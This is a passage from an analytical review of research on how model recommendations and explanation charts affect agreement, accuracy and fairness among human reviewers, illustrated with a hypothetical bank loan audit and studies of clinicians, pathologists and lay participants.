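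Researchers often neglect such changes. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to it. They separate the effect of seeing assistance for the first time from the effect of getting used to it, which together make up the overall effect of having assistance throughout. If a new chart cut disagreement by 6 points in its first week, but disagreement then rose by 4 points as people began to skim the chart, the lasting benefit would be 2 points. They also measure the effect of losing assistance after relying on it, compared with never having had it.

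Their proposed trial randomises people instead of cases. Some always have the assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. For the duplicate-file audit, the bank would assign reviewers to these schedules and pair reviewers on the same schedule. This design protects against carry-over but needs more reviewers, because a few unusually strict people in one group can distort the result. A small bank may have to accept a less precise result or run the trial jointly with other banks.

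### Does noise soften bad advice?

One simulation suggests that noise audits may be less useful than they look, and that noise can be beneficial. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulated four officers who wander among 1,000 residents and decide whom to detain. Each officer who meets a resident has a prior belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that the resident is guilty. Advice changes this to *z*^β, and the officer detains the resident if the result is at least 0.5. A β of 1 is neutral, a lower β favours detention, and a higher one favours release. Algorithmic advice has no noise, while human advice adds a random shock to the belief.

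Noise weakened the effect of biased advice. Under the formula, if prior beliefs are spread evenly, neutral advice leads officers to detain half the people they meet, and a β of 0.5 raises this to 75%. Adding evenly spread shocks of up to 0.5 in either direction lowers it to about 67%. This reduces both wrongful and correct detentions, so whether it is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

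The total number of people detained varied no more from run to run with noisy advice than with noiseless advice. The variation came from chance meetings between officers and residents, while random errors in individual decisions largely cancelled out. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that it may be hard to trace variation in an organisation's results to noise in individual judgments, and question whether noise audits are feasible.

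Steady totals don't show that reviewers make consistent decisions. Asha and Ben each refuse 30 of the 100 new loans, so the bank's refusal rate would be the same whichever of them reviewed the files, even though they agree on only 20 of those refusals. An audit with duplicate files avoids this problem because it compares decisions on the same person. The simulation has no explanations and its officers don't learn, so it can't show whether a chart would add helpful or harmful noise.

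### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose Asha and Ben are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of files, because both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If a persuasive chart then leads them both to follow a model that is right 70% of the time, they will agree on every file, but each will be wrong on 30% of files instead of 20%.

The same can happen with estimates. Wahid and colleagues give the book's formula for overall error: mean squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise. When the four reviewers moved halfway to the model's 38%, their standard deviation fell from 10 points to 5 and their average rose from 18% to 28%. If 38% of applicants like this one default, their mean squared error fell from 500 to 125. If only 18% do, it rose from 100 to 125, even though they agreed more. The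 bank can't tell which of these happened from the spread alone, so it needs repayment records.

Disagreement can help identify the files that need more attention. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure where a person and a model judge a case independently and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. If each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first person and the model agree on 62% of cases and are right in about 90% of those. The second person decides the other 38%. Overall accuracy is about 83%, better than the person or the model alone. But if the people are right 60% of the time and the model 90%, the procedure gets 79% right, which is worse than the model alone, because the second person too often overrules the model. The gain also depends on the first person judging without having seen the model's answer,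 and reviewers at most banks would have seen it.

Agreement among experts can provide information that is missing from outcome data. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-abuse hotline whose model predicted whether a child would be removed from home. Call workers also care about risks that help other than removal could reduce. The researchers trained a second model to predict the workers' decisions and looked for cases where it was confident and no single worker's past decisions had much influence on the prediction. These included high-risk cases that the removal model did not fully capture. Training on the workers' decisions in such cases improved the model's precision on them.

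This method infers consistency from ordinary records in which only one person handled each case, so it takes less work than having several people review the same case. But it can't replace an audit, because it doesn't measure inconsistency. If the second model can't predict a decision, the workers may disagree or the model may be poor. The researchers also warn that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice.

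*Behavioral Scientist's The Benefits of Statistical Noise* points out that removing variation can remove useful information when a question has no single right answer. Discussion doesn't always reduce variation. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated disease risks in a plan to release sihek, a kingfisher from Guam. After a second round of estimates, noise had risen for nine of the 20 quantities, fallen for seven and stayed the same for four. Averaging the answers would give the planners one number for each risk, but they would also want to know that the experts' estimates differed widely.

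The bank could treat the foreign repayment letter the same way. If reviewers repeatedly split over such letters, the bank could find out how well applicants with foreign records repay and write a rule for them. Pressing Asha and Ben to agree before the bank had this information would only hide that it was missing.

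## Evidence on whether reviewers reach the same decisions

The bank could use a duplicate-file audit to find out whether its chart makes Asha and Ben agree more often. Most published experiments on agreement test the simpler question of whether people agree more after seeing a model's recommendation. They show how much a recommendation can increase agreement without a chart.

### Estimating apartment prices

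Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 643 laypeople in the United States online and had them estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments, then review their estimates. Participants first practised on ten other apartments, seeing the real price after each guess. They then estimated the 30 prices from facts such as floor area, number of rooms and maintenance fee.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of reviewing their 30 price estimates. One group went through their estimates again, and a second did so while seeing a model's estimate of each price. People in the other three groups each compared 15 pairs of apartments. One of these groups got random pairs. The other two got pairs that software had picked because the person's estimates put them in the opposite order from most people's, and one of those two groups was also told that most people would disagree with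 them.

The researchers measured consistency by the distance between each person's estimate and the average estimate for that apartment. The table shows how much this distance shrank after the review and how much closer people's estimates came to the real price.

| Way of reviewing | Estimates changed | Closer to the group average by | Closer to the real price by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $2,000 | $8,000 |
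| One by one, with the model's estimate | 67% | $122,000 | $105,000 |
| Random pairs | 29% | −$8,000 | less than $1,000 |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| Selected pairs, with a note about the mismatch | 43% | $26,000 | $28,000 |

The small changes after plain review and random pairs could be due to chance. People who reviewed their estimates without help changed more than a quarter of them, but their estimates ended up no closer together. The $122,000 change therefore came from the model's advice, which was a single number per apartment with no explanation.

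People moved 65% of their estimates towards that number, copying it exactly in nearly half of those cases. They left 33% unchanged and moved 2% away from it. Such uneven reliance can make estimates more spread out, but it didn't here. If the people who moved partway went about halfway, the variance formula from the previous section implies that this mix reduces the spread unless the average first estimate is nearly two standard deviations from the advice.

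The model was also fairly good, with an average error of about $143,000. In a pilot study on criminal risk, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right only 58% of the time, and it had no significant effect on consistency. Agreement rose for some cases and fell for others, typically those where people had started with the right answer and wrong advice changed some of their minds. A bank therefore can't assume that a recommendation will make its reviewers more consistent. Professional reviewers may also gain less than laypeople, because they start with more knowledge.

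### Reviewing cases in pairs

The selected pairs brought people's judgments closer together without telling them the answer. To build the software, the researchers had 800 other people compare 1,000 pairs of apartments, with 20 people judging each pair. They then trained a model on these votes to predict which apartment most people would call more expensive. Its predictions matched the majority's view 98% of the time and the actual price order 88.5% of the time, although it was given no prices.

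The method could therefore suit decisions that have no agreed right answer or whose outcomes take years to appear. A bank, for example, would need its reviewers' opinions about which of two applicants is riskier, but not repayment records.

Selected pairs reduced disagreement by much less than the model's estimates did, partly because they covered fewer apartments. The same apartment could appear in up to three pairs, so 15 pairs covered only about 17 of the 30 apartments. People changed 69% of the estimates they could review in pairs, slightly more than the 67% they changed with the model's advice.

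Comparing pairs also can't reveal that someone's estimates are all too low. A person who prices every apartment 30% below its value can still put every pair in the right order, so the software would find nothing to query. The results reflect this limit. Agreement on how the 30 apartments ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.15 with selected pairs and by 0.12 with the model's estimates, but agreement in dollars improved far more with the model's estimates. In the terms of the previous section, pairwise review probably reduces pattern noise but leaves most level noise.

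For the bank, this would mean showing Asha a file she refused next to one she approved, even though most of her colleagues would consider the approved applicant riskier. She might notice that she had given too much weight to a foreign credit record. But she would not find out that she is generally stricter than Ben. To show that, the bank would have to compare their approval rates on similar files.

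Telling people about the mismatch made no difference. The researchers suspect that people who see two apartments side by side can already guess what most others would say. They also warn that any method of this kind can pull people towards the majority and silence minority views. For example, if Ben were the only reviewer who knew how foreign credit bureaus work, software trained on his colleagues' opinions would keep prompting him to reconsider.

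### Doctors reading images

Several medical studies have had doctors read the same images with and without software. Sadik, López-Urdaneta and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Increases the Agreement among Physicians Classifying Focal Skeleton/Bone Marrow Uptake*, asked ten physicians in Sweden and India to read PET/CT scans of 48 patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma. The physicians looked for focal uptake, meaning spots in the skeleton or bone marrow that absorb an unusual amount of a radioactive tracer. Six months later they read the scans again, this time with software that marked suspicious spots in red.

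Mean kappa over the 45 pairs of physicians rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but the range across pairs widened from 0.25–0.80 to 0.19–0.94. Two physicians reading a patient's scan would therefore agree more on average, though the most divided pair might agree less. The 0.19 comes from a single pair and 48 patients, few of whom had focal uptake, so the drop from 0.25 could easily be chance.

The rise in the average is also less certain than it looks. The study reports a p-value of 0.005, but its test treats the 45 pairs as independent observations even though they all come from the same ten people. The study also had no group that read the scans twice without the software, so six more months of practice may account for some of the improvement.

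When the physicians judged whether the bone marrow as a whole absorbed a lot of tracer, the software also showed them the ratio of uptake in the spine to uptake in the liver, where anything above 1 counted as high. Mean kappa rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. For 9 of the 32 patients with a ratio above 1, most physicians still called the uptake low. These nine patients had ratios between 1.1 and 1.3, so perhaps the physicians didn't think such a small excess mattered.

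The bars on a loan chart are more like a ratio of 1.2 than a red mark. A red mark shows everyone where to look, but each reader has to decide how much a ratio or a bar matters. Asha and Ben can both read "6 points" and disagree about whether that is a lot. This is only an analogy, and the two tasks in the study differed in other ways.

Agreement rose much more in *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments* (Dy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Ninety self-identified pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that stained positive for Ki67, a marker of cell growth, in ten breast cancer samples. The software coloured the cells it counted as positive or negative and displayed the percentage it calculated. With the software, Fleiss' kappa for whether a sample reached 20%, a threshold used in choosing treatment, rose from 0.40 to 0.86. The researchers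 excluded 26 of the 116 people who finished because each was wrong by more than 20 percentage points at least once. This removed some of the disagreement from the main analysis, although the accuracy results looked similar with everyone included.

In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five doctors checked 82 X-rays of young children's hips for fractures twice, the second time with software that drew boxes around suspected fractures and gave a confidence score for each. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between readers, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The abstract attributes this rise to the junior readers, but the methods section describes the statistic as agreement among all five.

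In that study, accuracy barely changed for the two senior radiologists but rose from 73% to 82% on average for the other three doctors. Agreement probably rose because the less experienced doctors came closer to the senior ones, and because people who are right more often also agree more often.

The red marks, coloured cells and boxes all showed where on an image the software found something. None of the displays listed how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Every group that got the software's verdict also saw the marks, so the studies can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of marking the evidence.

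### Clinicians who rate explanations differently

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. A model had predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. For each patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP feature-importance chart, a small decision tree that could be read as if-then rules, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the variables depend on one another. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide.

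The researchers matched the clinicians into five pairs with similar experience, each with one specialist in infectious diseases and one in emergency medicine. Both members of a pair rated explanations for the same ten patients. No pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, for any of the three methods, even though weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For example, it counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 6.

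Although these clinicians disagreed about how clear or useful the explanations were, they usually made the same decision. After seeing all three explanations, they said whether they agreed with the model's prediction, and on average they agreed with 86% of predictions. Two clinicians judged each of the 50 patients, so 14 of the 100 judgments were rejections, and the pairs can have disagreed on at most 14 patients. They therefore reached the same verdict for at least 72% of patients.

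Half of the 50 predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted a wrong one at least 36 of the 50 times they saw one. The wrong predictions always came last, after five correct ones, which may have encouraged the clinicians to trust the model. A prediction counted as wrong if it didn't match whether the hospital had admitted the patient during the pandemic. Some of those admission decisions may have been debatable, and the two clinicians who thought aloud seemed to find the patients with wrong predictions harder.

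The study can't show whether SHAP contributed to the 86% agreement, because the clinicians gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations and never judged the patients without the model or with the prediction alone. The prediction could account for all of the agreement. SHAP may still have contributed, since it was the clinicians' favourite of the three explanations, and the two who thought aloud spent only 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, compared with over 30 on each tree.

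### How closely clinicians followed advice about sore throats

Another study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), gave different explanations to different people. In it, 121 clinicians judged whether patients had strep throat from a short description and a photo of the throat. For the first four patients, they also saw the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. For the next four, they saw a mock-up AI's verdict and one of three kinds of supporting information.

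One group saw the AI's accuracy figures. Another saw a feature-importance chart with bars for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue. The last group saw photos of similar patients along with some who had the opposite diagnosis. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs by hand and made every verdict correct, without telling the participants.

| Information shown with the verdict | Clinicians | Agreement with the verdict | Standard deviation | Strep cases identified | Strep-free patients identified |
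|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | 39 | 69% | 17 points | 62% | 77% |
| Feature contributions | 39 | 63% | 20 points | 60% | 65% |
| Similar patients | 43 | 76% | 16 points | 62% | 90% |

People with the feature-importance chart followed the advice least and varied most in how often they followed it. Only the difference in average agreement between this group and the similar-patients group was statistically reliable.

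The standard deviations could reflect chance alone, because each clinician judged only four patients with the AI. If everyone in the feature-importance group had the same 63% chance of agreeing with the AI on each patient, the standard deviation would be about 24 percentage points, which is more than the 20 that Gomez and colleagues observed. The results therefore show no sign that the chart split clinicians into some who followed the AI and others who doubted it, although four patients each are too few to rule this out.

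How often clinicians agreed with the AI also differs from how often they agreed with one another, but here the first puts limits on the second. If a share *p* of clinicians say that a patient has no infection, two clinicians picked at random give the same diagnosis with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Clinicians who were shown similar patients got an average of 90% of diagnoses right for the two strep-free patients, so they must have agreed with one another at least 82% of the time. Those who were shown feature contributions got 65% right, so they can have agreed at most 79% of the time, and that would require everyone to be right about one patient and only 30% to be right about the other.

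On the two strep-free patients, the similar-patients group was more consistent than the feature-importance group. No group saw the verdict alone, so this comparison doesn't show whether feature contributions made clinicians more or less consistent than having no explanation. The group with accuracy figures came closest to seeing the verdict alone, and the difference between 69% and 63% could be chance.

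The comparison with the Centor score is even harder to interpret. Clinicians using the score found only 10% of strep cases, but it gave those patients a likelihood of 11–17%, which is unlikely to prompt a positive diagnosis, while the AI displayed "positive". Clinicians also said they trusted the AI less than the Centor score when the AI came with feature contributions or accuracy figures, even though they agreed with the AI more often.

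The clinicians also had to say what they would do next. Those with the feature-importance chart would have sent strep-free patients for a test 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those shown accuracy figures and 40% for those shown similar patients. These differences could be chance, but the clinicians within each group clearly differed. If everyone with the chart had tested one patient and not the other, each person's rate would have been 50%, with a standard deviation of zero. The actual standard deviation was 37 percentage points. As with Carol's request for card statements, a study that recorded only the diagnosis would have missed this disagreement.

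### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists checked photos of the retina for early signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes. They reviewed one set of images without the model's help, one with its prediction and confidence, and one with both of those plus up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Comparing the last two sets measures what the explanation adds. Each set had 60 images, and the model was right about 75% of them by design.

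Comparing the last two stages isolates the effect of the boxes if the images are equally hard and practice doesn't affect the results. Calculating Fleiss' kappa at each stage would show how each addition affected agreement. The researchers set out to measure accuracy, speed and confidence, and report that support with the boxes made the ophthalmologists faster and more accurate on difficult images.

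The boxes usually contained a lesion that readers could look for themselves. When the researchers compared the boxes with lesions that ophthalmologists had marked on 65 images, 96% of the boxes contained one. A chart of credit features doesn't point to anything similar that a reader can check, so it might not affect agreement in the same way.

No published experiment seems to have compared how often reviewers agree when they see only a model's recommendation with how often they agree when they also see a feature-importance chart. Some existing experiments may have collected the data needed for this comparison. In the alert study by Weerts and colleagues, for example, all the students saw the model's confidence score, and some also saw a SHAP chart for the same case. The researchers reported only accuracy, which doesn't show how often the students agreed. An accuracy of 60% could mean 52%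 agreement if 60% of students were right on every case, or complete agreement if all of them were right on the same 60% of cases.

To find out which of these is closer to the truth, someone would need the number of people who gave each answer on each case, with and without the chart. The same formula would then turn those counts into agreement rates. This reanalysis would take little work for anyone who has the original answers. A new experiment with professional reviewers would be better, but the reanalysis could show whether the effect is large enough to justify one.

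### What experience changes

Experienced reviewers may follow a model less. In the hip study, they seemed to benefit less from the software because their unaided accuracy was already close to its 88%. Earlier research on child-welfare workers also found that less experienced workers followed risk scores more closely.

In Pavia, by contrast, clinicians with more years of experience agreed with the model more often, particularly among the infectious disease specialists. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with the model least, in 70–80% of cases. With only ten clinicians, any of these patterns could be due to chance. The two who had expressed scepticism about AI still agreed with 90% of the predictions, so reviewers' stated opinions of AI may be a poor predictor of who will override it.

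People's training also affects what they want from an explanation. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their answers, while emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency physician liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts that emergency staff already have in their heads. At a bank, a reviewer who used to work in fraud and one who used to work in a branch might look for different things in the same chart, even if they have equal years of experience.

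### Seeing the same evidence or following the same advice

Reviewers can reach the same decision because the software helps them notice the same facts, or because they all accept its answer. An agreement statistic doesn't distinguish between these two causes. They are easier to tell apart when the software is wrong, or when reviewers have reason to reject part of its advice.

The Ki67 study looks mostly like people accepting an answer. In nine of the ten samples, the average estimate with the software was within 0.6 percentage points of the number on the screen. These are the four samples with the highest true percentages:

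| True percentage | Software's figure | Average estimate without it | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | 17.8% | 28.6% | 18.0% |
| 23.7% | 22.0% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 28.2% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 30.3% |
| 27.8% | 33.9% | 19.6% | 32.3% |

In the last sample, the software's figure was about 6 points too high and pulled the average estimate to 4.5 points above the truth. The share of participants who gave the majority answer on whether the sample reached 20% rose from 57% to 98%. Participants had been told to count individual cells, with 500 as the denominator, but their median time per sample was 6.4 seconds with the software and 7.5 seconds without it. That is too little time to count 500 cells, although the coloured cells may have let people check at a glance that the software's figure was plausible.

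Deferring to the software was still a good policy here. On that last sample, participants were off by about 8.5 points without it and 5.6 points with it. For the sample with a true figure of 23.7%, 77% of the estimates made without the software were on the wrong side of the 20% threshold, while 97% of those made with it were on the right side. In the apartment study, people copied the model's price exactly for almost a third of their estimates, and their accuracy also improved because the model was better at predicting New York prices than they were.

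In the PET/CT study, by contrast, the software seems to have helped the ten physicians agree on which patients to count as positive without making them count many more. It flagged 14 of the 48 patients as having suspicious spots, so the physicians would have given 140 positive readings if they had all accepted every flag. They gave 96, compared with 92 before they had the software. They evidently rejected many of the flags, including one false alarm that nine of the ten dismissed both times. This fits the idea that the marks directed their attention to the same places and they then judged for themselves.

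Pairwise review comes even closer to convergence without deference, because participants who weren't told about the mismatch had no recommended answer to copy. They moved 69% of the pairs they saw towards the majority's order. Some may have guessed that they were being shown a pair because they had ordered it wrongly. If so, they could have swapped the order without thinking, and their accuracy would still have improved because the software was usually right about real prices.

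None of this evidence shows how a feature-importance chart affects reviewers' decisions. In the only study here where reviewers judged real predictions while viewing a SHAP chart, they disagreed about the explanations but accepted most predictions, both correct and incorrect. Their similar decisions seem to reflect deference to the model more than a shared understanding, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell whether the chart encouraged that deference.

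The bank could test this by copying some old applications and changing the income that goes into the model, so that the score and the chart are wrong but the payslips in the file are right. One group of reviewers would see only the score, and a second group would also see the chart, which includes a long bar for income. If the chart helps reviewers understand the score, more of the second group should check the payslips and agree to override the model. If it mainly makes the score more convincing, more of them will agree to follow the model. Agreement could rise by the same amount in either case, so the bank would have to record which decision the reviewers agreed on.

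## Fairness when reviewers use explanations differently

If Asha refuses someone whom Ben would have approved, that applicant can complain that the decision depended on which reviewer handled the application. A woman or a recent migrant might complain instead that the bank refuses people like her too often, regardless of the reviewer. Either complaint could be valid without the other.

People who complain that a decision depended on who opened the file are appealing to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. But people can disagree about which similarities count. Asha thinks an applicant with a foreign bank's letter is like anyone else with a short credit history, while Ben thinks the applicant is like someone with a long one. A duplicate-file audit avoids this disagreement because the files it compares are identical.

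Complaints about how a group is treated concern group fairness, which has several measures. Demographic parity compares approval rates. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) explains that under US anti-discrimination law, it counts as evidence of adverse impact if one group's approval rate is less than four-fifths of the other's. Other measures compare errors. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of people the bank refuses among those who would have repaid, and the wrongful approval rate is the share it approves among those who would have defaulted. "Equal opportunity" means that two groups have the same wrongful refusal rate, and "equalised odds" means that both error rates match.

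### Equal recommendations and unequal refusals

Suppose the bank's model treats two groups of applicants alike, but reviewers overturn its refusals more often in one group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals the model recommends | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals that reviewers overturn | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
| Final refusals | 140 | 170 |

The approval rates are 86% and 83%. Their ratio is 0.97, so the bank passes the four-fifths test, although its refusal rate is 21% higher for group B. An audit of the model alone would find no gap between the groups.

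Reviewers who agree perfectly can produce these figures. Suppose every reviewer overturns a refusal if and only if the file contains a letter from an employer. If 60 of the 200 people in group A have such a letter and 30 of the 200 in group B do, the bank refuses 140 people in group A and 170 in group B, and a duplicate-file audit finds no disagreement. Whether the rule is fair depends on how well the letters predict repayment and why fewer people in group B have one.

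The way the bank assigns files can also create the gap. Suppose lenient reviewers overturn 35% of refusals and strict ones 10%, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If lenient reviewers handle 80% of group A's files and 20% of group B's, perhaps because each branch serves its own neighbourhood, the overturn rates are 30% for group A and 15% for group B, even though no reviewer treats the groups differently. Assigning the files at random would bring both rates to 22.5%.

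Random disagreement, on the other hand, need not create a gap between groups. If every reviewer overturned 22.5% of refusals at random, each group would have about 155 final refusals. Two reviewers would disagree on 35% of the files that the model recommended refusing, so applicants would have a strong complaint that their outcomes depended on luck, but this would affect both groups equally.

The counts of 140 and 170 also don't show how many people the bank refused wrongly. Suppose that in each group, everyone the model approved would repay, and so would 100 of the 200 people it refused. If half of the 60 people whose refusals were overturned in group A would repay, and all 30 in group B would, the bank wrongly refuses 70 of the 900 people in each group who would repay. The wrongful refusal rates are equal, but reviewers have approved 30 people in group A who would default and none in group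 B. This suggests that they wanted stronger evidence before overturning a refusal in group B.

Economists have a test for such double standards. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* applies it to US judges, who were 3.6 percentage points more likely to set money bail for Black defendants than for white ones. That gap alone doesn't establish bias, because the defendants may have differed in risk. The test therefore compares people in each group who only just got the favourable decision. If judges apply one standard to everyone, these people should misbehave at the same rate in both groups. The bank could compare repayment in the same way, using applicants its reviewers only just approved. Comparing everyone whose refusal the reviewers overturned could mislead, since group B's 30 might include more people who were obviously safe.

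### Features that stand in for a protected trait

A model can treat people differently by a protected trait, meaning one such as gender or race that discrimination law covers, without having that trait as an input. This can happen through a proxy, which is another feature that carries some of the same information. Goyal and colleagues give the examples of zip code for race, length of credit for age, and university attended for gender. A reviewer who is worried about discrimination might therefore be wrongly reassured when gender and nationality don't appear on the feature-importance chart.

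The loan chart may already contain a proxy for being a migrant. The applicant's credit history is short because they moved to the country three years ago, and the model adds 6 points to their predicted risk for the short history. If many migrants have short records, the model raises the predicted risk of migrants as a group, even though the chart correctly labels the bar "length of history". The bar can't show how much of the 6 points reflects the applicant's borrowing habits rather than where they used to live.

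Proxies can have large effects. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a machine learning algorithm for pretrial release in New York City, trained without data on race or ethnicity. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

A chart can also mislead by showing a bar for gender when the model never uses it. One version of SHAP can do this if gender correlates with a feature the model does use. To find out whether a model disadvantages a group, somebody has to compare its predictions and errors across groups, which requires knowing each person's group.

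### What highlighting gender does to decisions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how people respond when an explanation does or doesn't reveal the use of gender. They recruited 600 laypeople online to judge whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. All participants saw a model's recommendation, but a third saw no explanation, which makes this one of the few studies that can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the recommendation.

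The other participants also saw LIME explanations that highlighted the most predictive words. One group saw explanations of a model that used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other group saw explanations of a model that used words predictive of gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies for which the two models gave the same answers. Both models were right about eight people, but mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors, so their results on these biographies were equally unfair.

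| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in mistaking professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in mistaking teachers for professors | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who saw gendered words overrode the model more often than those who saw task-relevant words. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers work, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. Participants who gave the model the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. But people who thought the model was unfair were no better at telling its right answers from its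 wrong ones, so they made more correct overrides and more incorrect ones.

The highlights narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women by changing which people participants misclassified. Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of female professors for teachers, compared with 22% of male professors. Seeing gendered words highlighted made them more likely to call a woman a professor and a man a teacher, whether or not it was true. A recruiter looking for professors would miss fewer women with the highlights, but would also contact more women who teach in schools. This is progress if the goal is equal error rates, though the recruiter is no better at recognising professors.

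The task-relevant words are more worrying for a bank, because its charts also show features that are sensible for a lender to consider, such as income and credit utilisation. In the experiment, people who saw task-relevant words thought the model was fairer and followed it more often when it made stereotyped mistakes about men. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who built misleading explanations that hid a model's use of sensitive features behind correlated ones that looked legitimate. A lender could therefore make a model look fair without changing its predictions.

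Several of the shifts in overriding were marginally significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. The researchers also chose biographies in which every wrong recommendation matched a stereotype, so overrides that went against the stereotype were likely to narrow the gap. If a model's mistakes fell evenly on men and women, the same suspicion could create a gap.

### Noticing bias and acting on it

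Goyal and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they showed people a loan chart that included gender. Their 350 participants, also laypeople, predicted whether applicants on a lending website would repay on time. The researchers took real loans and invented a gender for each borrower, so that women were more often late and a model trained on the data rated applicants lower for being female. Some participants saw gender on the applicant's profile, while others saw a university instead, which could be a women's college. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The ratio of these approval rates is 0.67, well below four-fifths.

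Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. After everyone had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some of the participants who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| Comparison | Awareness of unfairness | Women's approval rate relative to men's |
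|---|---|---|
| Gender on the profile: chart or no chart | Higher with the chart | Lower with the chart |
| University on the profile: chart or no chart | No clear difference | Lower with the chart |
| University, no chart: before or after learning of the bias and the link to gender | Higher after | No clear difference |
| University, with chart: before or after learning of both | Higher after | Higher after |
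| University: chart and both warnings, or none of these | Higher with all three | No clear difference |

The chart helped people see that a model using gender was unfair, but they still approved fewer women. When the model used a proxy for gender instead, they didn't notice the unfairness. People with the chart wrote comments about applicants from women's colleges such as "The applicant didn't go to a good college", apparently taking the negative bar as information about the college. In the earlier experiments, people also made up sensible reasons for whatever a chart contained, but here the made-up reason counted against women.

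Warnings undid the harm the chart did, but people with the chart and all the warnings made no fairer decisions than people with neither. This study therefore gives a bank no reason to add the chart if it only wants fairer approvals, though a bank that wants its reviewers to notice a proxy might still use the chart and warnings together.

The chart also raised measured accuracy, but the researchers estimated who would repay from data in which they had deliberately made women pay late more often. Turning down more women therefore looks more accurate. The same problem can arise with real repayment records if past discrimination affected who got loans and on what terms.

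The two experiments had different results when an explanation revealed gender. They used different tasks and measures of fairness, which may be enough to explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Schoeffer and colleagues showed one group almost nothing but gendered words, so a person who rejected those had no other reason to accept the recommendation. On the loan chart, gender was one bar among several. One participant who agreed that a woman would pay late explained, "The large amount of negatives aside from gender still point towards being late." That can be a fair argument, but it also makes it easier for people to accept a biased prediction that they are uncomfortable with. A study presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 likewise found that altering the explanations could change how fair people's decisions were.

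### Professionals and judges

Laypeople have no employer to answer to and no experience of lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues instead recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for a European Commission experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did well.

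A third of the professionals chose applicants without advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither gender nor nationality. The advice consisted of an overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus sign for each feature, based on LIME. The researchers told participants whether relying on their model could lead them to discriminate.

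Participants followed the generic model about as readily as the fair one. Without a model's advice, they had favoured women. The fair model's advice removed that preference, and the generic model's advice turned it into a preference for men. The fair model did not remove the bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none. Nobody saw a grade without the signs, so the study can't show whether the explanations made any of this better or worse.

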